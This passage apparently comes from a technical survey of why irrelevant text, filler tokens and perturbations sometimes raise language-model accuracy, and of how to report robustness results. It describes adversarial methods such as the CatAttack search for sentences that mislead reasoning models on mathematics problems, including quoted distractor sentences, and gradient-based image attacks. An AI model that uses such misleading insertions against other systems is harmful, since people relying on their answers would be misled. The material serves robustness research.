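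Truncation explains Llama 2's results less well. It accounts for much of the model's low accuracy in the same configuration, but not for the improvement with random documents. Accuracy rose from 9.1% to 22.9% even though cut-off errors increased slightly, from 49% to 53% of all responses.

When Llama 2 could use 100 tokens, random documents still raised its accuracy by 14 points, probably because of the instruction. With the gold document alone, "NO-RES" appeared in 51.7% of Llama 2's errors, or 23% of all its responses, although the answer was always in the prompt. Some responses in the study named a person and then added "NO-RES". The revised instruction raised accuracy by 27 points with the gold document alone, but by only ten with 14 random documents. With that instruction, adding the random documents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

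With this instruction, none of the five models gained more than 0.02 points from random documents. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a second instruction, which asked for a short answer, or "Unsure about answer" if the model was not sure. With it, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from 14 random documents. The option to abstain may have contributed again, but the other four models had the same option and did not benefit.

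The reason random documents would counteract a bad instruction is less clear. They stand between the instruction and the question, and Mazuryk and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to follow early instructions less reliably as the prompt gets longer. A model that was less affected by the instruction to abstain or to answer in five tokens would do better on this test. Moving the instruction to the end of the prompt would check this explanation, because the added documents could no longer separate it from the question.

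The reproduction leaves part of the original finding unexplained. Mazuryk and colleagues did not test MPT with the new prompts, although it had gained the most when the gold document was present. They also used the new prompts only with the gold document present. They confirmed the gain of about 35% for ordinary search results under the original conditions, but did not check whether it remains without the "NO-RES" option.

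These findings still make a formatting explanation for Vicuna's gains more plausible. Vicuna was also an early chat model whose unreadable answers counted as wrong. If irrelevant text can raise Llama 3's accuracy by 53 points mainly by preventing malformed responses, it could raise Vicuna's by seven points in the same way. Without Vicuna's raw responses, though, this is only an analogy.

### Filler tokens and repeated prompts

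Irrelevant text might also help a model work out the answer. In a transformer, each position in the text can use results from earlier positions. If the model has to answer immediately, extra tokens after the problem provide more positions for intermediate results. For (17 − 5) × (8 + 6), one position could store 12 and another 14, and the model could combine them when it produces the answer. Extra tokens help less with long chains of dependent steps, because each token still passes through a fixed number of layers.

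Filler has to come after the problem, according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tokens cannot use information from later tokens, so filler placed before the problem could not store anything about it.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post, reports that older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) did not benefit from such tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that language models can learn to use filler, but only with special training and on narrow algorithmic tasks.

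Newer models can do this without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on generated arithmetic expressions and 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to answer with a number, without writing out any reasoning. In one condition, a count up to 100 followed each arithmetic problem, and a count up to 300 followed each competition problem. In another, the prompt contained ten copies of each arithmetic problem or five copies of each competition problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each change.

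| Model | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeated | Competition, filler | Competition, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 → 58.7 | 46.8 → 59.8 | 45.2 → 51.0 | 45.2 → 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 → 56.8 | 43.2 → 60.3 | 39.4 → 46.1 | 39.4 → 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 → 31.8 | 53.2 → 68.3 | 46.1 → 53.3 | 47.1 → 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 → 26.2 | 25.0 → 33.3 | 27.0 → 29.1 | 27.0 → 31.0 |
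| GPT-4o | 15.0 → 14.2 | 15.0 → 14.3 | 19.2 → 18.4 | 19.2 → 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 → 10.3 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 16.6 → 16.9 | 16.6 → 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 6.8 | 10.9 → 10.6 | 10.9 → 11.4 |

Opus 4.5's gains are too consistent to be chance. Without a real effect, a difference as large as its gain on competition problems would occur less than once in a million experiments. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt repeated the competition problems.

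Greenblatt's controls suggest that the tokens themselves caused the gain, rather than the prompt's description of them. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored about 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, so the kind of filler hardly mattered. The prompt normally described the filler numbers as extra space to process the problem. When it called them "distractor tokens" instead, accuracy was still 51.1%. When it mentioned filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, hardly better than the 45.2% baseline.

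These controls do not show what the model computes in the extra positions. Greenblatt did not examine the models' internal activity and leaves open whether filler helps only with arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, since filler cut its arithmetic accuracy by 21 points, although filler helped it on competition problems and repetition helped it on both.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repetition on a wider range of tasks by giving seven models the whole prompt twice. When the models did not reason in writing, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, about half of them drops in accuracy.

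Every token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes the first copy of the options without the question, but has already processed the question when it reaches the second copy. As expected, repetition helped more with this order than when the question came first. The gains were especially large on a task designed to show the effect, in which models had to give the 25th name on a list of 50. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%.

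As a control, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with an equally long string of full stops and told the model to ignore them. This did not improve performance, so in their experiments the gain came from the repeated content, not the prompt's length. Greenblatt's positive results with filler came mostly from newer models. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and filler did not help it in either.

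Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with five significant gains and one loss in 28 comparisons. Models that write out their reasoning already produce extra tokens to work with and often begin by restating the question.

### Whether a suffix could add computation

The tautological suffixes in PromptRobust probably did not give Vicuna useful extra computation, because Vicuna reads from left to right and the suffixes came before the premise and hypothesis. Their positions therefore could not store anything about either one. This argument does not apply to Flan-T5-large and UL2, whose encoders read the whole input in both directions, but the suffixes lowered those two models' scores on average.

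The suffixes may have been long enough to help. The longest tautology has 20 words, and counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 46.8% to 56.5%, which was most of the gain it got from counting to 100. A stronger objection is that the models in PromptRobust were too old to benefit from filler. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from it in Greenblatt's tests, even when it was in the right place, and Vicuna was weaker than GPT-4.

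The extra-computation explanation doesn't fit the results with random documents either. Llama 2 gained accuracy only when the random documents came before both the gold document and the question, where their positions could not store information about either one. When the random documents came between the gold document and the question, their positions could have stored information about the gold document, but Llama 2's accuracy fell sharply.

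Text added at the end of an item could work as filler, however. Naik and colleagues put two of their three tautologies there, after the hypothesis, and Yuan and colleagues later did the same with language models. If a capable recent model has to answer without reasoning, almost any string in that position might raise its accuracy, including random characters added by an attacker.

### Irrelevant personas in training

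Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, report much larger gains from irrelevant text, but they also trained their models on such text. For each problem, they had DeepSeek-R1 write a persona, a passage of background text that they joined to the problem. Some personas were related to the problem, some were unrelated, and some came from a randomly chosen field. They fine-tuned eight models on sets of about 1,000 worked problems, with or without personas, and tested each model with and without personas.

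The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks. Figures with personas are averages over the three kinds of persona. LIMO is a carefully selected training set, and OpenThought is barely filtered.

| Training set | No personas | Personas only in the test | Personas only in training | Personas in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 61.6 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
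| OpenThought | 68.8 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 74.0 |

Only the second column of results resembles an attack, in which a model is given irrelevant text that was not in its training data. In that condition, personas lowered average accuracy with both training sets.

With OpenThought, using personas in both phases beat using none by about five points. Huang and Guo also report a much larger gain, 35 points, on two sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. That figure compares the best of nine combinations with the same trained model tested without personas, but training with personas had made that model much worse at problems without them. Compared with a model trained and tested without personas, the gain is about 16 points.

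With LIMO, a model trained with personas did equally well whether or not the test included them. The slight improvement over no personas must therefore come from the training. Differences of more than 12 points between combinations are not visible in the average.

The experiment separates training from testing, and related personas from unrelated ones. Whether the personas were related made no consistent difference. But Huang and Guo did not test meaningless filler or a single fixed passage, so the experiment can't show whether irrelevance matters or whether any extra text would have the same effect. The scores are also imprecise, because each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Huang and Guo describe single runs for this model, but its score of 63.67% on one set does not correspond to a whole number of problems. At least some scores without personas therefore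 seem to be averages over several runs, while the scores with personas are consistent with single runs.

### Text that misleads

Irrelevant text can also make models less accurate, even models that reason before answering. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automated search called CatAttack to find sentences that mislead models on mathematics problems. GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, and another model checked whether DeepSeek V3's answer became wrong. Like TextAttack, the search skipped problems the model already got wrong, so it could not find additions that corrected a wrong answer. It succeeded on 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When Rajeev and colleagues checked these by hand, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original.

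Three sentences that can be appended to any problem were tested on a sample of 225 problems. The table shows each model's error rate with each sentence, as a multiple of its usual error rate. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

| Sentence appended | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
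| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

In the paper's detailed results, the sentence about cats does not raise the chance of a wrong answer for R1 and raises it by about a quarter for the smaller model. This contradicts the abstract, which states that the sentence more than doubles that chance.

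The last row is also misleading, because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. R1's usual error rate was 1.5%. If that is the rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts without any added sentence would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems. Rajeev and colleagues report 4.5% with the sentences added. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and they report 8.0%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so chance would explain somewhat less of the reported error rates. The separate results for each sentence are better evidence of harm.

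The sentences also made the models' reasoning longer. R1's responses were more than twice as long as the original in 16.2% of cases, and the smaller model's in 32.5%. Some of these would have been longer on a second attempt anyway. If a test limits response length, longer reasoning could cause the same kind of truncation that lowered Llama 3's scores.

Text closely related to the question does more harm. In the experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 58.6% with 14 random documents but only 41.2% with 14 distracting ones. Both sets of documents had the same length and position and came from the same collection, so their content must have caused the difference in accuracy.

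Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question q and a passage p that does not contain the answer, and tell it to respond "NO-RESPONSE" if it finds no answer there. The distracting effect is

DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value close to 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer anyway. The scores correlated highly across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The irrelevant passages that a search system ranked near the top were the most distracting. When a second system re-sorted the results, the top irrelevant passages were even more distracting. Passages with higher scores reduced accuracy more when they appeared with the gold document.

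Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write distracting passages. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, one passage gave his son's birth date. Others mentioned a wrong answer but denied it or presented it as uncertain. Many of these passages contain something that the model answering the question could mistake for the answer, unlike dots, random words and most random documents.

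The CatAttack sentences partly fit this pattern. "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" suggests a wrong answer, and the advice about savings contains a percentage that a model might use in a problem about money. The sentence about cats contains no number and did the least harm to R1. But three sentences are too few to establish the pattern, and the sentence about cats harmed the smaller model as much as the suggested answer did.

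Irrelevant text that doesn't suggest a rival answer is less likely to mislead a model, but it helps only if something in the clean setup was holding the model back. In the clearest cases, this was either a prompt that led to malformed answers and needless abstentions or a ban on written reasoning. When Mazuryk and colleagues fixed the prompt, random documents had almost no effect or did slight harm. When written reasoning was banned, added text helped only fairly capable models, and meaningless text should help only when it follows the problem.

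A model's tendency to abstain can make the same text helpful in one test and harmful in another. A passage that makes the model more willing to answer can raise accuracy when the prompt includes the gold document, as it probably did for Llama 2, but it counts as distracting when the answer is missing from the prompt.

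## Accuracy as the perturbation grows stronger

Most of the gains so far were measured by comparing a clean input with a single perturbed version, which does not show whether more of the same perturbation would help further or start to do harm. A strength curve can show this because it plots accuracy against the size or amount of a perturbation. Strength may be the share of misspelt words for typos, the largest change to any pixel for images, or the number of random documents added to a prompt. Phi-2's accuracy rose with the first two random documents, then fell below its starting level as more were added.

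People use "non-monotone" in two ways. It can describe a curve that changes direction, where a model's accuracy on a task rises with a little of the perturbation and falls with more. It can also describe an effect whose sign varies between prompts, tasks or models at the same strength. The tautologies in PromptRobust had the second kind of effect, raising Vicuna's accuracy on MultiNLI and lowering it on CoLA. We don't know whether their effect also reverses with strength, because the project's logs contain only one suffix per prompt.

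### A misplaced cut-off

A simple model shows how accuracy can rise and then fall as the perturbation grows stronger. Suppose a classifier gives each item a score and assigns it to class A if the score is above a cut-off c, and to class B otherwise. The classes are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 for A and −1 for B. The best cut-off is 0, halfway between the means, but this classifier uses 0.8, so it chooses A too rarely.

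A perturbation of strength s now adds s to every score. Accuracy becomes

½ · Φ(1 + s − c) + ½ · Φ(1 − s + c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The first term comes from class A and the second from class B.

| Strength s | Accuracy on class A | Accuracy on class B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 96.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
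| 1.6 | 96.4% | 57.9% | 77.2% |
| 2.4 | 99.5% | 27.4% | 63.5% |

Adding s to every score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by s. At a strength of 0.8, the perturbation moves the effective cut-off to its best position. At 1.6, the effective cut-off is as far below that position as it was above it at the start, and beyond that, accuracy is lower than it was without the perturbation.

As with Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections, the gain comes only from removing an existing bias, and moving the cut-off to 0 would eliminate it without any perturbation. No shift would improve the accuracy of a classifier whose cut-off was already at 0, and a shift of 0.8 would lower it from 84.1% to 77.2%.

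In the same model, a perturbation can raise one classifier's accuracy and lower another's. A second classifier, with its cut-off at −0.8, chooses A too often. It also starts at 77.2%, but a shift of 0.8 lowers its accuracy to 63.5%. The average over the two classifiers falls steadily as the shift grows, from 77.2% to 73.8% at 0.8 and 65.6% at 1.6, so it doesn't show the first classifier's gain of almost seven points.

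Random noise, which moves some scores up and others down, would not help either classifier. But it can help a classifier whose cut-off is so far out that most items of one class fall short of it. With a cut-off of 2, the classifier correctly identifies only 15.9% of class A, and its overall accuracy is 57.9%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 moves more of class A past the cut-off and raises accuracy to 62.1%. With a standard deviation of 5, accuracy is 57.2%, slightly lower than without noise.

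Physicists and neuroscientists call this effect stochastic resonance. *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images* (2025) describes it as noise helping systems with some kind of threshold to detect weak signals, with performance following a bell-shaped curve as noise increases. But correcting the threshold works better than adding noise, and would raise accuracy to 84.1% in the example. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) makes the general point that stochastic resonance occurs only in systems that could also be improved by changing something other than the noise.

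### Why a rising curve counts against an attack

When an attacker searches for the worst perturbation, accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget grows. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Clean accuracy is accuracy at a budget of zero, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed it either.

In the threshold model, an attacker who can choose any shift between 0 and s would leave the scores unchanged until s passed 1.6. Worst-case accuracy would stay at 77.2% until then and drop afterward, reaching 63.5% at 2.4. The rise in accuracy at 0.8 appears only if the attacker always applies the full shift, even when a smaller one would lower accuracy more.

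If measured worst-case accuracy rises with the perturbation budget, the search has missed a harmful perturbation that it had already found with a smaller budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this kind of reasoning to examine nine defences for image classifiers from the same machine-learning conference. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient of the loss, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or steps that have no derivative. The harmful images still existed, but the usual search could not find them. With better ways of estimating the gradient, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

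"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five warning signs that a defence only hides useful gradients from the attacker. A larger limit on distortion does not make the attack more successful, and an attack with unlimited distortion still fails on some images. One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, and attackers without access to the model's internals beat those who have it. Random sampling also finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks do not. In each case, an attacker with more resources does no better than one with fewer, or fails at something that should be easy.

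*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends routinely plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget. If an attack's success rate ever falls as the budget grows, the guide describes the attack as "likely flawed". It also notes that no classifier can beat random guessing at the end of the curve, where an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any image solid grey.

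A defence can pass these checks and still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one that shows none of the five signs but fails against an attack that accounts for its randomness. A flat curve of attack success against perturbation budget is also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, the success rate of attacks with full access to convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the budget grew 16-fold. The paper concludes that perturbation size and attack success are largely unrelated. But the attacks already succeeded on most images at the smallest budget, which left little room for a rise, and a better search might have found successful perturbations for some of the other 6%.

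The check does not apply to random typos or fixed suffixes, which involve no search for the worst case.

### Label leaking

A large rise of this kind appeared in an experiment on protecting image classifiers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used adversarial training, which means that they attacked some of the training images and taught the classifier to label them correctly anyway. They replaced half of every batch of 32 images in this way. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method:

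x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its true label and L is the loss. Pixel values range from 0 to 255. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes a single step, moving each value in that direction by the full ε allowed.

The table gives accuracy on 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each row, the classifier was trained and tested with the same attack. The attack in the second row pushes the image towards the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, without using the true label.

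| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the first attack raised accuracy by 12.1 points, or about 6,050 images, giving a PDR of −0.16. The gain is far too large to be sampling error.

Kurakin and colleagues believe that the attack revealed the correct labels to the classifier. Suppose the classifier mistakes a photograph of a dog for a wolf. The attack uses the true label, so it adds a faint pattern designed to make the image look less like a dog. With the label "wolf", it would have added a different pattern. During training, the classifier sees many such patterns with the correct labels, and it can learn that a pattern directed against "dog" means the answer is "dog". The attack adds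 the same kind of pattern to test images, so the classifier gets the attacked photograph right even though it gets the clean one wrong.

They call this label leaking, and say a label has leaked if the classifier is right about an attacked image made with the true label but wrong about a version made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many small steps, presumably because this made the patterns more varied and harder to recognise. The rise between ε = 2 and ε = 8 fits this account, since a stronger pattern should be easier to recognise.

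Leaked labels do not always raise overall accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits, they found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy fell and nobody had noticed the leak.

Their remedy is to build the attack without the true label, for instance by using the label that the classifier predicts. In the example, the attack would then add a pattern directed against "wolf", which carries no information beyond the classifier's own prediction. They also argue that the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, which equals 1 − PDR, should never exceed 1 for a successful attack, and they call attacks that break this rule "defective".

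Even without the leak, a one-step attack is not a good test of robustness. Another of their classifiers, trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, was 74.0% accurate under that attack at ε = 4. A classifier trained the same way was 7.5% accurate when the attack took many small steps within the same limit.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports a similar rise in a classifier that had never trained on attacks using true labels. The classifier correctly labelled 92.3% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under the fast gradient sign method, accuracy fell to 86.0% at ε = 2 but reached 95.2% at ε = 16.

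Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. The attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and then moves in a straight line, so it can go past the point where the loss peaks along that line. On a sample of 128 images, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient further along the line. For ε between about 1 and 3, the two pointed in slightly opposite directions on average, so going further lowered the loss again.

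Other results support the idea of overshooting. Under the one-step attack towards the least likely class, even the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary comparison classifier rose slightly, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that adversarial training can distort a classifier's gradients so badly that they are less useful to an attacker than random directions, and that starting with a small random step made the one-step attack stronger.

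Overshooting explains why accuracy recovers after a dip, but it is a weaker explanation for why accuracy ends up above the clean score. To exceed the clean score, the attack has to correct images that the classifier had misclassified. Na and colleagues still used the true label when they attacked the test images, so the direction of the step depended on the right answer. Repeating the test with predicted labels would show whether the gain requires the true labels.

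Label leaking cannot explain the gains in PromptRobust, because a suffix shared by every item cannot encode the answer to each one. It could still occur in a language model trained on attacks fitted to each item using its true label.

### Typos and inserted characters

In most recent tests on language models, accuracy falls as the perturbation grows stronger. For *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelt 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in questions from four datasets, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. They used 1,000 questions per dataset and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Average accuracy over four open models fell at every step, from 74% on clean text to below 40% at the highest rate.

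They also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which hardly changed average accuracy at any strength. At a rate of 10%, both kinds of typo lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, while fillers raised it in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in the other eight. The changes from fillers ranged from −1.9 to +1.1 points. Accuracy typically varied by up to a point between seeds, so chance could account for most of these changes. Viewed alone, the largest gain, from 69.8% to 70.9% for Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, could be mistaken for evidence that fillers help.

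*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie et al., 2026) tested six models on 3,360 French items, each with a lightly and a more heavily altered version. The edits removed apostrophes or accents or added typos, and the heavier version kept every edit from the lighter one. Accuracy fell at all 12 steps, two per model. The total losses were small, between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the smallest drop, from 78.07% to 78.04%, was a single item.

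Performance also declined in studies with much higher typo rates. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Average performance fell as the rate rose. It fell least on natural language inference, and the Qwen models' average barely changed at 10%. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used five random sets of typos and rates up to 75%, and also found a clear decline. A 5% typo rate lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy from 91.26% to 86.45%. Most of these curves are averages, so they could hide gains for individual models or tasks.

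Accuracy does not always fall as the perturbation grows stronger. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put typos in every fourth, third or second word of legal questions, and at least one of the three models did not get worse with every increase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found one kind of error, converting characters to full width, that did not lower average accuracy. Some models still lost accuracy with this error, and the paper treats the difference as noise.

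The choice of items can also make a rise in accuracy impossible, as it does in TextAttack. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) applied typos to between one and 16 tokens, but only in items that the model had answered correctly without typos, so every accuracy curve starts at 100%.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested a much heavier perturbation, meant to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. It inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every character of a problem. The test sets were GSM8K (about 1,300 school mathematics problems) and 100 programming problems from the Chinese site Luogu. The table shows three of the six models, all in a mode that reasons before answering. It gives one score per setting and no measure of spread.

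| Model and test | Clean | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | 3 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, GSM8K | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, GSM8K | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, GSM8K | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, Luogu | 60.8 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, Luogu | 55.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, Luogu | 53.2 | 17.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Across all six models and both tests, scores fell in 35 of the 36 steps. The exception was Qwen3-235B's rise from 23.0 to 24.0 on Luogu, a difference of about one programming problem.

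Zhuo and colleagues found a larger reversal when they inserted the visible letter "A" instead. With one "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the GSM8K problems, fewer than with two "A"s. They traced this to the tokeniser, which often merged a single "A" with neighbouring characters into one token. This garbled the text more than extra letters did. When they forced the tokeniser to treat every character separately, the reversal disappeared.

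A perturbation that looks weaker to a person can be stronger for the model. Even perturbations that insert the same average number of characters can differ in strength. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with exactly one invisible character after each visible one, but 25.8% with a random number between zero and two. A bend in an accuracy curve may therefore come from how the researcher measured strength.

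### Noise that seemed to help Gemini

The recent result that looks most like a beneficial dose of noise comes from a physics benchmark, *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can analyse simulated measurements of materials. A model receives a grid of numbers showing the signal's strength at each energy and momentum, usually with three solved examples, and has to recover a quantity such as the curve hidden in the grid. The benchmark has 38 kinds of question, each at five levels of noise or blurring, for a total of 190 questions. The noise does not change the correct answer.

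Scores generally fell as noise increased. But on one kind of question, where the correct answer is a parabola, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did better with a little noise. Without noise, its answer hardly resembled the parabola. At 10% noise it roughly followed the curve, and at 40% it wandered at random. Wong and colleagues suggest that slight noise may "nudge" a model away from a faulty shortcut.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one kind of question at three noise levels, and neither the figure nor the discussion of it gives the number of repeats. A second attempt at the clean grid might also have gone better. The improvement may have been small in terms of the score, too. For an answer that is off by d, the benchmark awards

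γ² / (d² + γ²)

where γ is 0.003 electronvolts for energies. An energy that is off by 0.1 electronvolts earns about 0.001 points out of 1, and one that is off by only 0.03 still earns just 0.01. A curve can thus look much better in a plot and gain almost nothing.

With 38 kinds of question, some curves will also peak in the middle by chance. If noise had no effect and the five scores for each kind differed only at random, the highest score would fall on one of the three middle noise levels three times out of five, giving about 23 such curves. Scores tend to fall as noise increases, so the expected number is lower, but one such curve is not surprising.

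Testing the model repeatedly on the same grids, with and without noise, would show whether the gain is real. If it is, and the explanation proposed by Wong and colleagues is right, the noise compensates for a fault in how the model handles the clean input, as with the misplaced cut-off. A prompt that steers the model away from the shortcut should then raise the clean score and remove the benefit of noise.

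## What an attack score measures and how to report it

When an attack raises a model's accuracy, the search may have failed, the model may have handled the perturbations well, or the model may be unreliable. The right interpretation depends on what the score is meant to estimate, which may be accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, average accuracy under the variation that ordinary users produce, or how consistently the model gives the same answer.

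### Worst case, average and consistency

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) measures the worst case by searching for the typos or word replacements in an instruction that lower accuracy the most. Llama 3 8B lost 19% of its clean score on average, and Flan-T5-large lost 6%.

An attack does not try every possible perturbation, so the accuracy it reaches is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound if the attacker may leave the input unchanged. If an attack raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, the higher figure therefore does not tighten the bound, and 80% is the better estimate of worst-case accuracy.

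The pseudocode from Agrawal and colleagues could return an instruction that raises the model's accuracy. In each round, the search moves to the most damaging new candidate, even if the current instruction does more damage. Keeping a record of the most damaging instruction so far, starting with the original, would prevent this.

To measure average accuracy, researchers randomly sample perturbations that users might plausibly produce. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sampled typos, synonyms and irrelevant strings for this purpose. The average can exceed clean accuracy, which suggests that this kind of variation does no overall harm. A rise from a single string is weaker evidence because it is only one sample.

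PromptRobust mixes the two approaches by averaging the results of searches over many prompts. This average probably overstates the loss for an ordinary user and understates what a determined attacker could do.

CheckList's invariance tests measure whether a model's answers stay the same when its input is perturbed. By this measure, even a rise in accuracy is evidence of a problem, because accuracy can't rise unless some answers change.

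Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without a suffix and 82 with it. The suffix corrects two of model A's wrong answers and makes none of its correct answers wrong. It corrects 12 of model B's wrong answers but makes ten of its correct answers wrong. No answer changes from one wrong option to another.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in accuracy | +2 points | +2 points |
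| PDR | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Attack success rate | 0 of 80 (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Unchanged answers | 98% | 78% |
| Questions right both times | 80 | 70 |
| Questions right at least once | 82 | 92 |

Accuracy and PDR are the same for both models. The attack success rate differs, but it doesn't count gains, so it would also be 0% for a model that gained 12 correct answers and lost none. If an attacker could decide question by question whether to add the suffix, model A would score 80% and model B would score 70%. Model B's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 70%, even though the suffix raised its score.

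The net gain could easily be chance for both models, with p-values of 0.5 and 0.83 on McNemar's test.

Invariance tests cannot detect a model that always gives the same answer, but contrast sets can. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items with different correct answers, and a model passes only if it gets every item right. Gupta and colleagues found that Flan-T5-11B passed far fewer sets than its accuracy on the original items would suggest.

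### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Many answers can change with little effect on accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits. Compression changes the model rather than the prompt, but it also produces gained and lost answers, which they call flips. Six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven tasks, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Counting changes from one wrong option to another would raise the flip rates by 20% to 40%.

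Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, which is surprising because models usually have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Also, when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is right.

Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small disturbances should therefore change wrong answers more easily. The most disruptive scheme for this model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

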